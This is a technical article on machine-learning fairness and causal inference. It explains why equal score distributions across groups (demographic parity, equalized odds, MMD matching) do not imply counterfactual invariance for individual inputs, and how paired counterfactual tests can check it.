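# Distribution matching and counterfactual invariance in learned models: what equal score distributions show, and how to test for more

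## Two meanings of "the model ignores this attribute"

Machine-learning models often take inputs that carry a property their predictions should not depend on, such as the name on a résumé, the sex of a patient, or the length of an answer being graded. Such a property is called a nuisance attribute. Saying that a model ignores a nuisance attribute can mean either of two things. Distribution matching means that the model's scores have the same distribution across groups with different values of the attribute. Counterfactual invariance means that each individual input gets the same score as the version of it that would have existed if the attribute had been different. A model can satisfy the group condition without satisfying the individual one, and this difference is central to much work on fairness, prediction across data sources, and the training of language models.

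A hypothetical résumé scorer passes 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Replacing the name on each man's résumé with a woman's name, and changing nothing else, makes 10 of the 30 passing résumés fail and 10 of the 70 failing résumés pass, so 30 still pass. The same happens when the women's résumés are given men's names. An auditor who compares pass rates would find nothing wrong, even though changing the name alone reverses the outcome for 20 of every 100 résumés.

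Real systems come close to this. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 pairs of emergency-department case descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name, and had five language models assign each description one of five urgency levels. With Mistral-Small-3.2, the shares of women and men who received one of the two most urgent levels differed by 0.2 percentage points. Yet 12.7% of the pairs received two different levels. The changes ran in both directions in nearly equal numbers, so they mostly cancelled in the totals. (Some were moves between less urgent levels, which would not have touched that particular rate anyway.)

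*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap in models that rank résumés against job posts. The mix of race and gender among the top résumés differed detectably from an even split for only 3.7% of posts on average, but about 46% of top-five résumés dropped out of the top five when the name was changed. The 3.7% somewhat understates the imbalance because the samples per post were small. When the researchers pooled posts by occupation, the figure rose to 31%. Some of the 46% reflects sensitivity to small edits in general rather than bias, since typos and lost line breaks sometimes moved the rankings about as much as names did.

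### The definitions

Write X for the input, Y for its true label, Z for the nuisance attribute and f for the model. X(z) is the input that would have occurred had Z been z, with everything that Z does not cause left as it was. X(z) and X(z′) together make a counterfactual pair. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a model that reads a product review and predicts how many readers will vote it helpful. If Z is the sentiment of the review, then "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!" could open the two members of a pair. They call f counterfactually invariant to Z if

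f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost surely, for all z and z′,

where "almost surely" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero.

Fairness researchers already had this condition under another name. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a predictor counterfactually fair if, for a person with given observed features, the prediction would have the same distribution had that person's protected attribute (race or sex, say) been different. Although this definition equates distributions rather than scores, Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that the two definitions are equivalent for any predictor that is a function of its inputs. Once we condition on everything the model reads, its actual score is a single number, so the counterfactual score can only have the same distribution if it is that number too.

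Distribution matching comes in two main forms. Marginal matching, called demographic parity in fairness, means that the score is independent of Z over all the data, written f(X) ⊥ Z. Conditional matching, called equalized odds, means that the score is independent of Z among cases with the same true label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants are qualified, a scorer that passes exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. Which form to enforce depends on how the data arose. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) lists ten group fairness metrics that are independence statements like these.

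### Structural causal models and three levels of question

Defining "would have occurred had Z been z" requires a model of how the data are generated, such as a structural causal model. This model has an equation for each variable, which determines that variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term that represents everything unmeasured. Intervening on Z means replacing its equation with Z = z and leaving the other equations unchanged.

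A counterfactual about one case takes three steps. Kusner and colleagues use car insurance as an example. Aggressive driving, U, causes both accidents and a taste for red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than others do but have no more accidents. In the simplest equation they use, the taste for red cars is X = A + U, where A is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a driver has A = 1 and X = 5.

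1. Abduction: infer the unmeasured part from what we saw. Here U = 4.
2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations forward with the same U. Now X = 4.

A premium proportional to X would fall from 5 to 4 for this driver, so an insurer who only deletes race from the inputs has not made the premium ignore race. A premium proportional to X − A stays at 4 in both worlds, because the insurer uses race to cancel its effect. This depends on the equation being right, and Kusner and colleagues concede that data generally cannot show whether it is, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

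Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): association, intervention and counterfactuals. For the résumé scorer they are:

- What share of the résumés with women's names pass?
- What share would pass if every résumé carried a woman's name?
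- Would this résumé, which passed under a man's name, have passed under a woman's?

The answers to the association and intervention questions can differ. If the women in the pool have more experience and the scorer marks down women's names, men and women may pass at equal rates, even though more women would pass if everyone had a man's name. A scorer has interventional equality when the intervention answer is the same for every value of Z. In Pearl's notation, this is P(f(X) | do(Z = z)) = P(f(X) | do(Z = z′)), where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. The scorer also has this property on our 200 résumés, since 60 pass if all the names are men's and 60 pass if all are women's. Kusner and colleagues reject interventional equality as a standard of fairness because it constrains only the average effect, so a scorer could meet it while strongly discriminating against half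 the population and strongly favouring the other half.

Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, distinguish intervention questions from counterfactual questions statistically. An intervention question requires only the separate distributions of outcomes under each value of Z, while a counterfactual question requires the joint distribution, or coupling, which specifies which outcome under one value goes with which outcome under the other. A randomized experiment reveals the separate distributions but does not determine the coupling. Wu and Wang class counterfactual fairness as a question about individual outcomes, the most demanding kind, while *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) places demographic parity at the level of association.

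| Property | Condition | Level | What a direct check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal matching | f(X) is independent of Z | Association | Scores and Z |
| Conditional matching | f(X) is independent of Z given Y | Association | Scores, Z and Y |
| Interventional equality | f(X) has the same distribution under do(Z = z) for every z | Intervention | An experiment that sets Z, or assumptions in place of one |
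| Counterfactual invariance | f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost surely | Counterfactual | Both versions of each input |

### Why practitioners match distributions

In medicine the coupling cannot be observed, because a patient either takes the drug or does not. A model can score the same résumé under two names with one extra query. But ordinary data contain each document only once, with whatever value of Z it happened to have, so someone has to write the second version. Swapping a name is easy, but many attributes are harder to change. For example, it is hard to reverse the sentiment of a long review while keeping everything that sentiment does not cause. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats ideal counterfactual texts as intractable and uses approximate rewrites by a language model instead.

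Matching does not require a second version of each document, only a value of Z for each one or a stand-in, such as a star rating for sentiment. Veitch and colleagues show that a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy marginal or conditional matching, depending on the causal structure of the data, so a model that fails the appropriate condition cannot be invariant. They propose training the model to satisfy that condition in the hope that it will also become invariant, but they acknowledge that their theorem does not show that matching implies invariance.

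To train for matching, one needs a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Pick a function of the score, average it within each group and subtract. MMD is the largest difference obtainable in this way from a certain class of functions. A kernel k, which measures how similar two scores are, fixes the class. In practice nobody searches through the functions, because the square of the MMD has a closed form, which *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives as

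MMD² = E[k(S, S′)] − 2 E[k(S, T)] + E[k(T, T′)].

Here S and S′ are independent draws from the scores of one group, and T and T′ from the scores of the other. The formula compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives the linear kernel as one that lacks this property. With k(s, t) = st, the formula reduces to (E[S] − E[T])², the squared difference of the means, so a group in which everybody scores 0.5 would match a group in which half score 0 and half score 1.

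For a binary attribute, Veitch and colleagues add to the training loss the MMD between the scores at Z = 0 and the scores at Z = 1. For conditional matching with a binary label, they compute this MMD separately among the cases with Y = 0 and those with Y = 1, then add the two values. Because S and T are independent draws, the formula has no term that compares a résumé's score with the score of the same résumé under another name. The penalty is therefore the same whether many résumés swap scores when the names change or none do.

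### What to settle before starting

Before choosing a method, someone who wants a model to ignore an attribute has to specify the attribute, which change to it counts, what stays fixed during that change, and how large a change in score matters.

It can be unclear which attribute a test changes. Kusner and colleagues read experiments that randomize the names on job applications as interventions on perceived race, which is one aspect of race. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship. Sometimes the model should not ignore the attribute. Young and Matthews left 22 sex-linked cases, such as prostate complaints, out of their gender swaps. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in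 race or gender and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects the correct answer. They trained for consistency only on pairs where it does not.

Different edits can give different results even when they test the same attribute. Young and Matthews found that changing gender and name together altered the urgency level DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned in 12.0% of pairs, while changing gender alone altered it in 11.0%. The direction of the changes differed more. When both were changed, the woman's case received the lower urgency level 2.15 times as often as the man's, compared with 1.57 times when only gender was changed. Replacing the name with another of the same gender and race still altered 9.9% of the levels, which sensitivity to gender cannot explain.

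Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, because it depends on what one thinks Z causes. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in the name line (name, title and pronouns) and in gendered wording, such as "technical lead" against "people manager". Five language models, each in two recruiter roles, estimated salaries, and the average was 1 to 3% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations. For 300 of the résumés, the researchers then combined each name line with each wording. Where they could detect an effect of the name line, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. The analyst has to decide whether the counterfactual should change the wording too. The wording should stay fixed if Z is the name on the page, but it should change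 if Z is gender and gender influences how people describe themselves. The same difficulty arises when Z is the length of an answer, since a longer answer usually says more.

Exact equality is a strict standard, and Demir and colleagues ask only for approximately equal behaviour. Part of any measured difference may be noise: when Young and Matthews sent identical inputs twice to another model, Gemini-3-Flash, 2 of 499 levels changed. Whether a change beyond noise matters depends on how the score is used. With a pass mark of 70, a two-point penalty rejects a candidate who would have scored 71 but makes no difference to one who would have scored 40. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, ranked decisions on census income data by the share of each score's explanation that came from protected attributes. The ranking did worse than chance at finding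 the decisions those attributes had changed, because it did not account for each score's distance from the threshold.

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. In the training method that Demir and colleagues study, what matters is how the scores of answers to the same prompt compare, not whether they clear a fixed threshold. If a prompt mentions a woman, adding the same bonus to every answer's score would therefore do no harm, however large the bonus. But even a small shift that changes which of two answers scores higher would teach the language model to answer women differently.

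## What equal distributions leave undetermined

An auditor sees 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women pass a résumé scorer and concludes that the scorer ignores the name. To get there, the auditor has to make three inferences, and any of them can fail even if the ones before it hold:

1. The pass rates are equal among all applicants, not only among these 200.
2. The rates would stay equal if someone set every name to a man's, or every name to a woman's (interventional equality).
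3. Each résumé would get the same result under either name.

More data would strengthen the inference from the 200 to all applicants. With 100 people per group and a pass rate near 30%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a test at the usual 5% level would miss a true gap of 10 points about two times in three. Weak dependence is harder to rule out, and it may be common. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) measures the share of possible distributions over causally linked variables that contain a real dependence below some small threshold. That share can be large even for sparse networks of 10 variables and a threshold of 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 becomes statistically significant only at around 40,000 observations.

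Establishing interventional equality takes an experiment that sets Z or an assumption about what else varies with Z; more data of the same kind is not enough. Even the reliable inference, from invariance to matching, needs such an assumption. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), which models applicants' sex, department and admission, proves that counterfactual fairness implies equal admission rates for men and women in models without confounding (hidden common causes). Fawkes and Evans state the general condition using a valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables S for which averaging P(score | S = s, Z = z) over the whole population's distribution of S gives the score distribution under do(Z = z). An invariant score must be independent of Z given any such set. Conversely, if the score is independent of Z given such a set, changing Z does not change the score's distribution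 at any value of S.

The inference from pass rates to individual résumés can fail even when the auditor has unlimited data and has randomized the names, and so knows the exact pass rate under each name. The rest of this discussion assumes both conditions.

### Four kinds of résumé

Fawkes and Evans isolate the problem in the smallest possible model, with a binary attribute Z, a binary outcome, and noise. Once the noise has a definite value, the outcome is a function of Z alone, and only four functions lead from {0, 1} to {0, 1}. If Z = 0 stands for a man's name, Z = 1 for a woman's name, and an outcome of 1 for a pass, the functions describe four kinds of résumé:

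- f(z) = 0 fails under both names.
- f(z) = 1 passes under both names.
- f(z) = z passes only under a woman's name.
- f(z) = 1 − z passes only under a man's name.

A complete causal model is then just a list of four shares that add up to 1. Let the pass rate be p under both names. The résumés that pass under a woman's name are those that always pass plus those that pass only under a woman's name, and the same holds for men's names. Since both totals equal p, the two kinds that switch must have the same share, s. That leaves p − s that always pass and 1 − p − s that always fail. None of these can be negative, so s can be anything from 0 to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The flip rate is 2s, and therefore

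0 ≤ flip rate ≤ 1 − |1 − 2p|.

At p = 0.3, all of the following scorers produce the same data:

| Always fail | Always pass | Pass only under a man's name | Pass only under a woman's name | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 49% | 9% | 21% | 21% | 42% |
| 40% | 0% | 30% | 30% | 60% |

Only the scorer in the top row is invariant. The scorer with a 20% flip rate is the one from the opening example. At 42%, a résumé's result under one name carries no information about its result under the other. At 60%, every résumé that passes under one name fails under the other. With p = 0.5, the flip rate can reach 100%, so a scorer that reverses its decision on every résumé would have the same pass rate under each name as one that never does.

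The range narrows as p approaches 0 or 1. If only 1% of applicants pass, at most 2% of résumés can flip, but those 2% could include everyone who passes.

The same arithmetic arises in product testing. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) considers an experiment with two versions of a page, A and B, in which half of the users shown each version click. Switching from A to B may affect nobody, or it may make everyone who would have clicked stop and everyone else start. The paper derives the tightest possible limits on the fraction of users harmed, which is half the flip rate when the click rates are equal. It uses the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which limit how often two events can coincide given how often each occurs.

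Additional information about each case tightens the limits. Suppose half of the applicants are experienced and pass 60% of the time under either name, while the other half never pass. The overall rate is still 30%, but at most 80% of the experienced half can flip and none of the rest, so the maximum falls from 60% to 40%. Information can also raise the minimum. If a woman's name adds 10 points to the pass rate for nursing jobs and subtracts 10 for engineering jobs, and the two kinds of job are equally common, the overall rates match but at least 10% of résumés must flip. Kallus proves that the minimum and maximum are equal only if, for practically every combination of recorded characteristics, the outcome under at least one of the two versions is constant. Kallus accounts separately for the uncertainty from a finite sample by putting confidence intervals around the limits.

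The pass rates don't determine the coupling, which in this model is the single number s. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) makes the coupling an explicit part of the theory instead of deriving it from causal equations. In one of its examples, 90% of patients survive a disease in the actual world and 90% survive in a counterfactual one. 89% survive in both worlds, 9% die in both, 1% survive only in the actual world, and 1% survive only in the counterfactual one. Someone who survived in the actual world then has about a 99% chance of surviving in the other. If the two worlds were independent, with the same 90% survival rate in each, 81% would survive in both and that person's chance would be 90%.

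### Continuous scores

Scores that vary continuously leave even more room. Let S be an input's score under one value of Z and S′ its score under the other, and let both have a standard normal distribution, with correlation r between them. The difference S − S′ is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2(1 − r), which makes the mean absolute difference

E|S − S′| = 2√((1 − r)/π).

This is 0.36 at r = 0.9, 1.13 at r = 0, and 1.60 at r = −1. The MMD is zero in every case because the two distributions are identical. Even at a correlation of 0.9, an input's score changes by more than a third of a standard deviation on average.

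Standardizing scores within each group, a common adjustment, produces this situation. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* takes a measurement, such as a test result, that is normally distributed in each of two groups, and scores each person by subtracting their group's mean and dividing by their group's standard deviation. The scores have a standard normal distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Suppose a person's score and the score they would have had in the other group are jointly normal with correlation r. For someone who scores 2, the score in the other group would then be normally distributed with mean 2r and variance 1 − r². If r = 0.9, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.44. If r = 0, the person's actual score gives no information about the other score, and if r = −1, the other score is exactly −2. Since each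 person belongs to only one group, no data show which r is right.

This example is evidence against a claim by Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), who argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that anyone can trivially modify an algorithm that satisfies demographic parity so that it also satisfies counterfactual fairness. They estimate each person's unmeasured characteristics from scores that already satisfy parity, then treat these estimates as fixed when the group changes. One can always compute a quantity that is independent of the group by construction, such as a person's percentile within their group. But this independence does not make the percentile a cause of anything, and a person at the 90th percentile of one group might have been at the 60th of the other. Their conclusion does hold under strong causal assumptions, for example that everyone would keep the same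 percentile if their group changed.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which studies systems that predict the results of actions, proves that even unlimited data and a perfect generative model can leave counterfactual outcomes ambiguous. In its example, one action gives an outcome U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The alternative action gives either U again or 1 − U. Both versions produce the same even spread under both actions, but if the first action gave 0.9, one version predicts that the alternative would have given 0.9 and the other predicts 0.1.

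Unequal distributions do show that some individual scores change. If 30% of résumés pass under one name and 40% under the other, the decision must change for at least 10% of them. For continuous scores, the smallest mean squared difference that two distributions allow is their squared Wasserstein distance, the least average squared movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. This minimum is zero when the distributions are equal. For example, if U is uniform on [0, 1], the minimum is zero for U and 1 − U, but the average absolute difference between them is 0.5.

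### What independence implies about invariance

The binary example has only two variables, but three propositions by Fawkes and Evans show that even a richer set of conditions, such as independence within each true label, each job category and each region, would not determine the individual answers.

No set of independence conditions implies a bound on P(Y(z) = Y(z′)), the probability that an outcome Y is the same under two values of Z, even when Y is binary (Proposition 4.4). The proof takes the binary example with p = 0.5 and adds any number of variables that are independent of everything else. Every independence condition that invariance could require then holds, but the agreement rate can still be any number from 0 to 1. The proposition covers only what follows from independence, and an auditor who also knows the pass rate can derive a bound. For example, if the pass rate is 30%, at least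 40% of résumés keep their result.

According to the second half of the proposition, the invariant models have Lebesgue measure zero among discrete models that satisfy the independences. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume. In the binary example with p = 0.3, the models that fit the data form a line segment from s = 0 to s = 0.3, and the only invariant one is the endpoint s = 0, which has zero length. The general proof uses the fact that a polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The condition for invariance becomes a polynomial equation in the model's parameters, and the binary example provides a point where the equation fails, so it fails almost everywhere.

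Proposition 4.5 extends these conclusions from outcomes to predictors. No set of independences implies that a non-constant function f is counterfactually invariant. If f has two possible outputs, no set of independences bounds how often f(X(z)) and f(X(z′)) agree.

Any function of variables that Z does not causally influence, directly or through other variables, is invariant. Proposition 4.6 states that for almost all discrete causal models, no other functions are invariant. This is because in a typical model every conceivable response to Z occurs with positive probability. If f depends on a feature that Z affects, then in some fraction of cases changing Z moves that feature between two values that f scores differently. If Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. This matters for fairness because many researchers believe that sex or race influences nearly everything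 one could measure about a person.

Fawkes and Evans give their own exception. Let X be a coin flip, 0 or 1, plus 2 if Z = 1. Z affects X, but whether X is odd or even depends only on the coin, so a function that returns only this is invariant to Z. This holds because Z = 1 always adds exactly 2. If it added 1 in even a tiny fraction of cases, the function would no longer be exactly invariant.

### What "measure zero" means for a trained model

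"Measure zero" means "probability zero" only if the model is picked at random from a continuous range, so these results do not show that a trained model is almost certainly not invariant. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* compares this with the rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line would almost certainly be irrational, but people encounter rational numbers all the time because they do not draw their numbers at random.

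The same kind of reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only when the structure of the graph makes them so, and never because several effects happen to cancel. They defend the assumption on the grounds that exact cancellation has measure zero. Applied to the résumé scorer, this argument would say that equal pass rates would be an extraordinary coincidence if names affected results, so names probably have no effect. Fawkes and Evans note the resemblance but draw the contrary lesson, because they start from the models in which the pass rates are already equal and ask how many of those are invariant. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different sets of models.

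For a model trained with a matching penalty, the coincidence argument fails because the developer made the distributions equal on purpose. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* describes a parallel in sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the water's salinity varies widely. Salt in the water affects the slugs' cells in several ways, but mechanisms including two cooperating ion pumps keep the internal concentration nearly constant. Animals without this balance died. An observer who saw only that internal and external salinity were independent would wrongly conclude that external salinity had no effect on internal salinity.

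Exact balance may not be necessary. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that in systems whose state keeps changing, an effect that varies with the state can almost vanish on average without fine-tuned parameters. A name effect that helps some résumés and hurts others could almost vanish in the same way.

Whether a trained model is invariant therefore depends on what its training selected for. A matching penalty is equally low for every s between 0 and 0.3, so it does not push s towards 0, though other parts of the training might. A penalty on the difference between the two scores in each pair pushes s down directly, and a scorer that never receives the name has s = 0 by construction. Neither method depends on how large the set of invariant models is.

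Proposition 4.6 is harder to get around by training, because it covers all functions. If the data-generating process is typical, no function f that uses a feature affected by Z is exactly invariant, however the developer found it. There are two ways around this. First, the data process may be special. For example, when an auditor changes only the name on a page, the other words are unaffected by Z, so any function of those words is invariant. Second, the developer can settle for approximate invariance, which is enough for many purposes. If changing Z alters a certain feature in only 1% of cases, a model that relies on that feature, and otherwise only on things Z does not affect, is not exactly invariant, but its output changes in at most 1% of cases.

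### Why randomized experiments leave the question open

Two scorers illustrate why randomizing the names does not reveal the coupling. Suppose half of the résumés in a pool have an even number of words, and changing the name doesn't change the word count. One scorer passes a résumé if its word count is even. The other does the same for men's names but passes odd word counts for women's names. Both scorers pass 50% of résumés under either set of names, so no experiment that randomizes names and compares pass rates can distinguish them. But switching a résumé from a man's name to a woman's always changes the second scorer's result and never changes the first's.

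XOR (exclusive or) combines two bits into 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If U is a fair coin flip, U and Z XOR U are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of Z. But when U is held fixed, changing Z flips Z XOR U and leaves U unchanged. Fawkes and Evans use this XOR construction to show that an outcome can have the same distribution under both values of Z, given any variables other than the outcome itself, even though each individual's outcome always differs between the two values.

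The insurance example from the first section has the same weakness. The premium, based on X − A, did not depend on race because X = A + U, and each driver's U (aggressive driving) was the same whatever their race. Suppose instead that each driver has one value of U for each race, both drawn from the same distribution. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* points out that no experiment could detect this change to the equation. But the premium would no longer be invariant, since a driver with U = 4 might have U = 1 if their race were different.

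Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures the missing information as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces all the counterfactual answers, given the results of every possible experiment. Emadi arranges n binary variables in m = n/2 pairs. Each pair has an input, which is a fair coin, and an output, which is either another fair coin or the XOR of that coin with the input. A hidden string of m bits records which rule applies to each pair. Fixing any set of the variables at any values gives the same distributions whatever the string is, but the counterfactual answers are different for every string. Someone who has all the experimental results therefore still lacks about m bits. With 200 variables, that is about 100 bits, and 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers fit the evidence equally well.

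A second construction raises the number of missing bits further. Each output is now the XOR of its own coin with any subset of the m inputs. Each of the m outputs may or may not depend on each input, so about m² bits are missing, or 10,000 for the same 200 variables. In both constructions, the gap is this large for nearly all hidden structures, not only the worst one.

Running more experiments does not help. If each experiment can have at most R different results, then t experiments can distinguish at most Rᵗ models. Here every model gives the same result, so R = 1 and Rᵗ = 1 for every t. Emadi contrasts this with another family, in which ordinary observation leaves m² bits about interventions unknown, but m well-chosen experiments recover all of them. Emadi built these families to make the gap large. They show how large it can get, but the gap for an ordinary résumé scorer may be much smaller.

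### Running the model on both versions

Giving a patient both drugs in turn would not reveal the coupling because the patient is not in exactly the same state the second time, as *Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) explains. The statistician Philip Dawid called counterfactual assumptions metaphysical, arguing that they have implications that no possible experiment could refute.

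A trained model does not change between queries, so an auditor can observe the coupling directly by scoring X(z) and then X(z′). If the model's output is partly random, the auditor has to repeat the queries or fix the random seed. In the example with a 30% pass rate, unlimited data on pass rates could not distinguish a flip rate of 0 from one of 60%. Ten pairs would nearly always distinguish them, since at a flip rate of 60% all ten would agree only about once in 10,000 attempts. Kallus's result leads to the same conclusion. Once the recorded characteristics include all the text except the name, a deterministic scorer's result under each name is fixed by those characteristics, so the upper and lower limits meet.

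The limit therefore applies to people who have only distributions, such as a regulator who receives pass rates by group or a researcher with a log of past scores but no access to the model. Less obviously, it also applies to a developer who has full access to the model but trains it only with an MMD penalty.

The test requires X(z′) as well as access to f. In the example with standardized test results, the formula for the score is completely known, but a person's score in the other group is still undetermined because nobody knows what their test result would have been. The same problem arises for a résumé scorer when Z is gender and changing it should also change the résumé's wording. Running the scorer on a guess at the new wording cannot show whether the guess is right.

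## When equal distributions do imply invariance

An analyst who cannot obtain X(z′) has to make assumptions about it, and some assumptions are strong enough that equal score distributions imply invariance. As before, "equal" means that the interventional distributions are equal.

### Inputs that Z does not affect

The simplest assumption is that Z affects none of the model's inputs, which makes the model invariant. Kusner and colleagues describe using only such inputs as the most straightforward way to achieve counterfactual fairness.

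A model of this kind is invariant even if it violates marginal matching. Suppose a model predicts from a patient's age alone, and Z is the brand of scanner that the hospital uses. The brand has no effect on anyone's age, so the model is invariant to it. But if hospitals with older patients tend to buy one brand, the score distributions will differ between brands.

Data can refute the assumption but cannot confirm it. If someone randomizes Z and the distribution of a feature shifts, then Z affects that feature. If the distribution does not shift, Z may still change the feature in individual cases, as in the XOR example. Confirming the assumption requires knowing how the inputs arose, as an auditor does after changing only the name on a page. When Z is race or sex, it may affect every available feature, leaving none that the model can use. Kusner and colleagues wanted to predict first-year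 grades using a survey of 21,790 law students, and judged that race and sex influenced both the entrance-exam scores and the earlier grades. One of their solutions was to estimate an unmeasured variable, "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The result then depends on whether they were right about how knowledge produces grades.

### Scores that keep their ranks

Rank preservation means that if one case scores higher than another under z, it would also score higher under z′. Let S be a case's score under z and S′ its score under z′. Rank preservation then says that S′ = T(S) for some strictly increasing function T. If S and S′ have the same continuous distribution function F, then for every s

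F(s) = P(S ≤ s) = P(T(S) ≤ T(s)) = P(S′ ≤ T(s)) = F(T(s)).

Wherever F is strictly increasing, this implies T(s) = s. F can be flat across a gap that contains no scores, but a score falls in or on the edge of such a gap with probability zero. So S′ = S almost surely, which is invariance. For example, a case at the 80th percentile stays there, and its score doesn't change because the 80th percentile is the same number in both distributions.

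Pass/fail results have too many ties for this proof, but a similar assumption works for them. If a woman's name never turns a résumé's fail into a pass, and pass rates are equal, then it never turns a pass into a fail either, because equal rates require as many switches in one direction as in the other. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, compare rank preservation to an assumption of this kind in epidemiology, that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. The triage models that Young and Matthews tested moved women's cases both up and down, although someone who suspects discrimination against one group may find a one-way effect natural.

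Rank preservation can fail even in an ordinary-looking scorer. Suppose a scorer rates leadership and teamwork out of 100, and the two ratings are independent with the same distribution. Under a man's name, it weights leadership 0.6 and teamwork 0.4. Under a woman's name, it swaps the weights. The scores have the same distribution either way. But a résumé with 90 for leadership and 50 for teamwork scores 74 under a man's name and 66 under a woman's, while a résumé with the ratings reversed goes from 66 to 74.

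When each case exists in only one version, no data can reveal such a failure. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues give three mechanisms for a measurement X that depends on an attribute A, which is 0 or 1, and on noise U, which is uniform between 0 and 1:

- X = A + U
- X = A + 1 − U
- X = U if A = 0, and X = 2 − U if A = 1

Under all three mechanisms, X is uniform between 0 and 1 when A = 0 and between 1 and 2 when A = 1. If a case with A = 0 and X = 0.8 had instead had A = 1, its X would have been 1.8 under either of the first two mechanisms and 1.2 under the last, which reverses everyone's rank. If the score is X − A, its distribution is the same in both groups under all three mechanisms, but under the last, this case's score would drop from 0.8 to 0.2. As before, randomizing A would not help distinguish the mechanisms. An analyst who can score both versions of a case can easily check the ranks,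 but can just as easily compare the scores directly, which makes the assumption unnecessary.

Researchers still rely on rank preservation when they cannot obtain the second version. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, consider a programme in which software decides each week whether a patient at risk of misusing opioids gets a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. They cite evidence that Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, which could lead the software to underestimate their pain. If a patient's report is at the 70th percentile among patients of the same group with the same recent history, their method uses the 70th percentile of the other group as the counterfactual report. It repeats this for the following weeks.

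This recovers the true counterfactual if each measurement is a strictly increasing function of a single unmeasured number. Zhang and colleagues show that their condition is weaker than the additive noise an earlier method required, so reports can be more spread out in one group than in another. But requiring a single number per measurement is still restrictive. The scorer with two ratings violates this requirement, because no single number per résumé determines the score under both names.

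### Strata that fix the input

Matching score distributions within strata, such as applicants for the same job with the same experience, is a stricter condition than matching them overall. Fawkes and Evans prove that it implies invariance if everyone in a stratum also has the same score, because a matching distribution can then contain only that score. Strata that fix the entire input also fix the score, which is why counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance turned out to be equivalent.

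The comparison has to be between the actual and counterfactual scores of the same cases. Comparing cases that have the same input but different values of Z can't show whether a model is invariant, because f(X) is constant once X is fixed, so every model passes. In the red-car example, a premium proportional to X is the same for all drivers with X = 5, whatever their race, but it is not invariant. The invariant premium, proportional to X − A, is 4 for a driver with A = 1 and 5 for a driver with A = 0. Kusner and colleagues explain that this difference doesn't contradict invariance, because the two drivers are different people, with different levels of aggressive driving, who happen to have the same X.

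Coarser strata narrow the range of possible flip rates, as sorting applicants by experience did earlier, but still allow flips. The maximum flip rate is zero only when everyone in a stratum gets the same result.

Real strata are rarely that fine. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes, but within departments the rates did not differ significantly. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* compares several definitions of a fair admissions process, assuming no hidden common causes. The weakest requires only that admission be independent of sex within each department, while the strongest require that no applicant's result would change if their sex were different and their department the same. Fewer causal models satisfy the strong definitions, but strongly fair models can produce any admissions data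 that weakly fair ones can. Identical rates for men and women in every department would therefore be equally consistent with a committee that ignored sex and one that favoured men on some applications and women on others.

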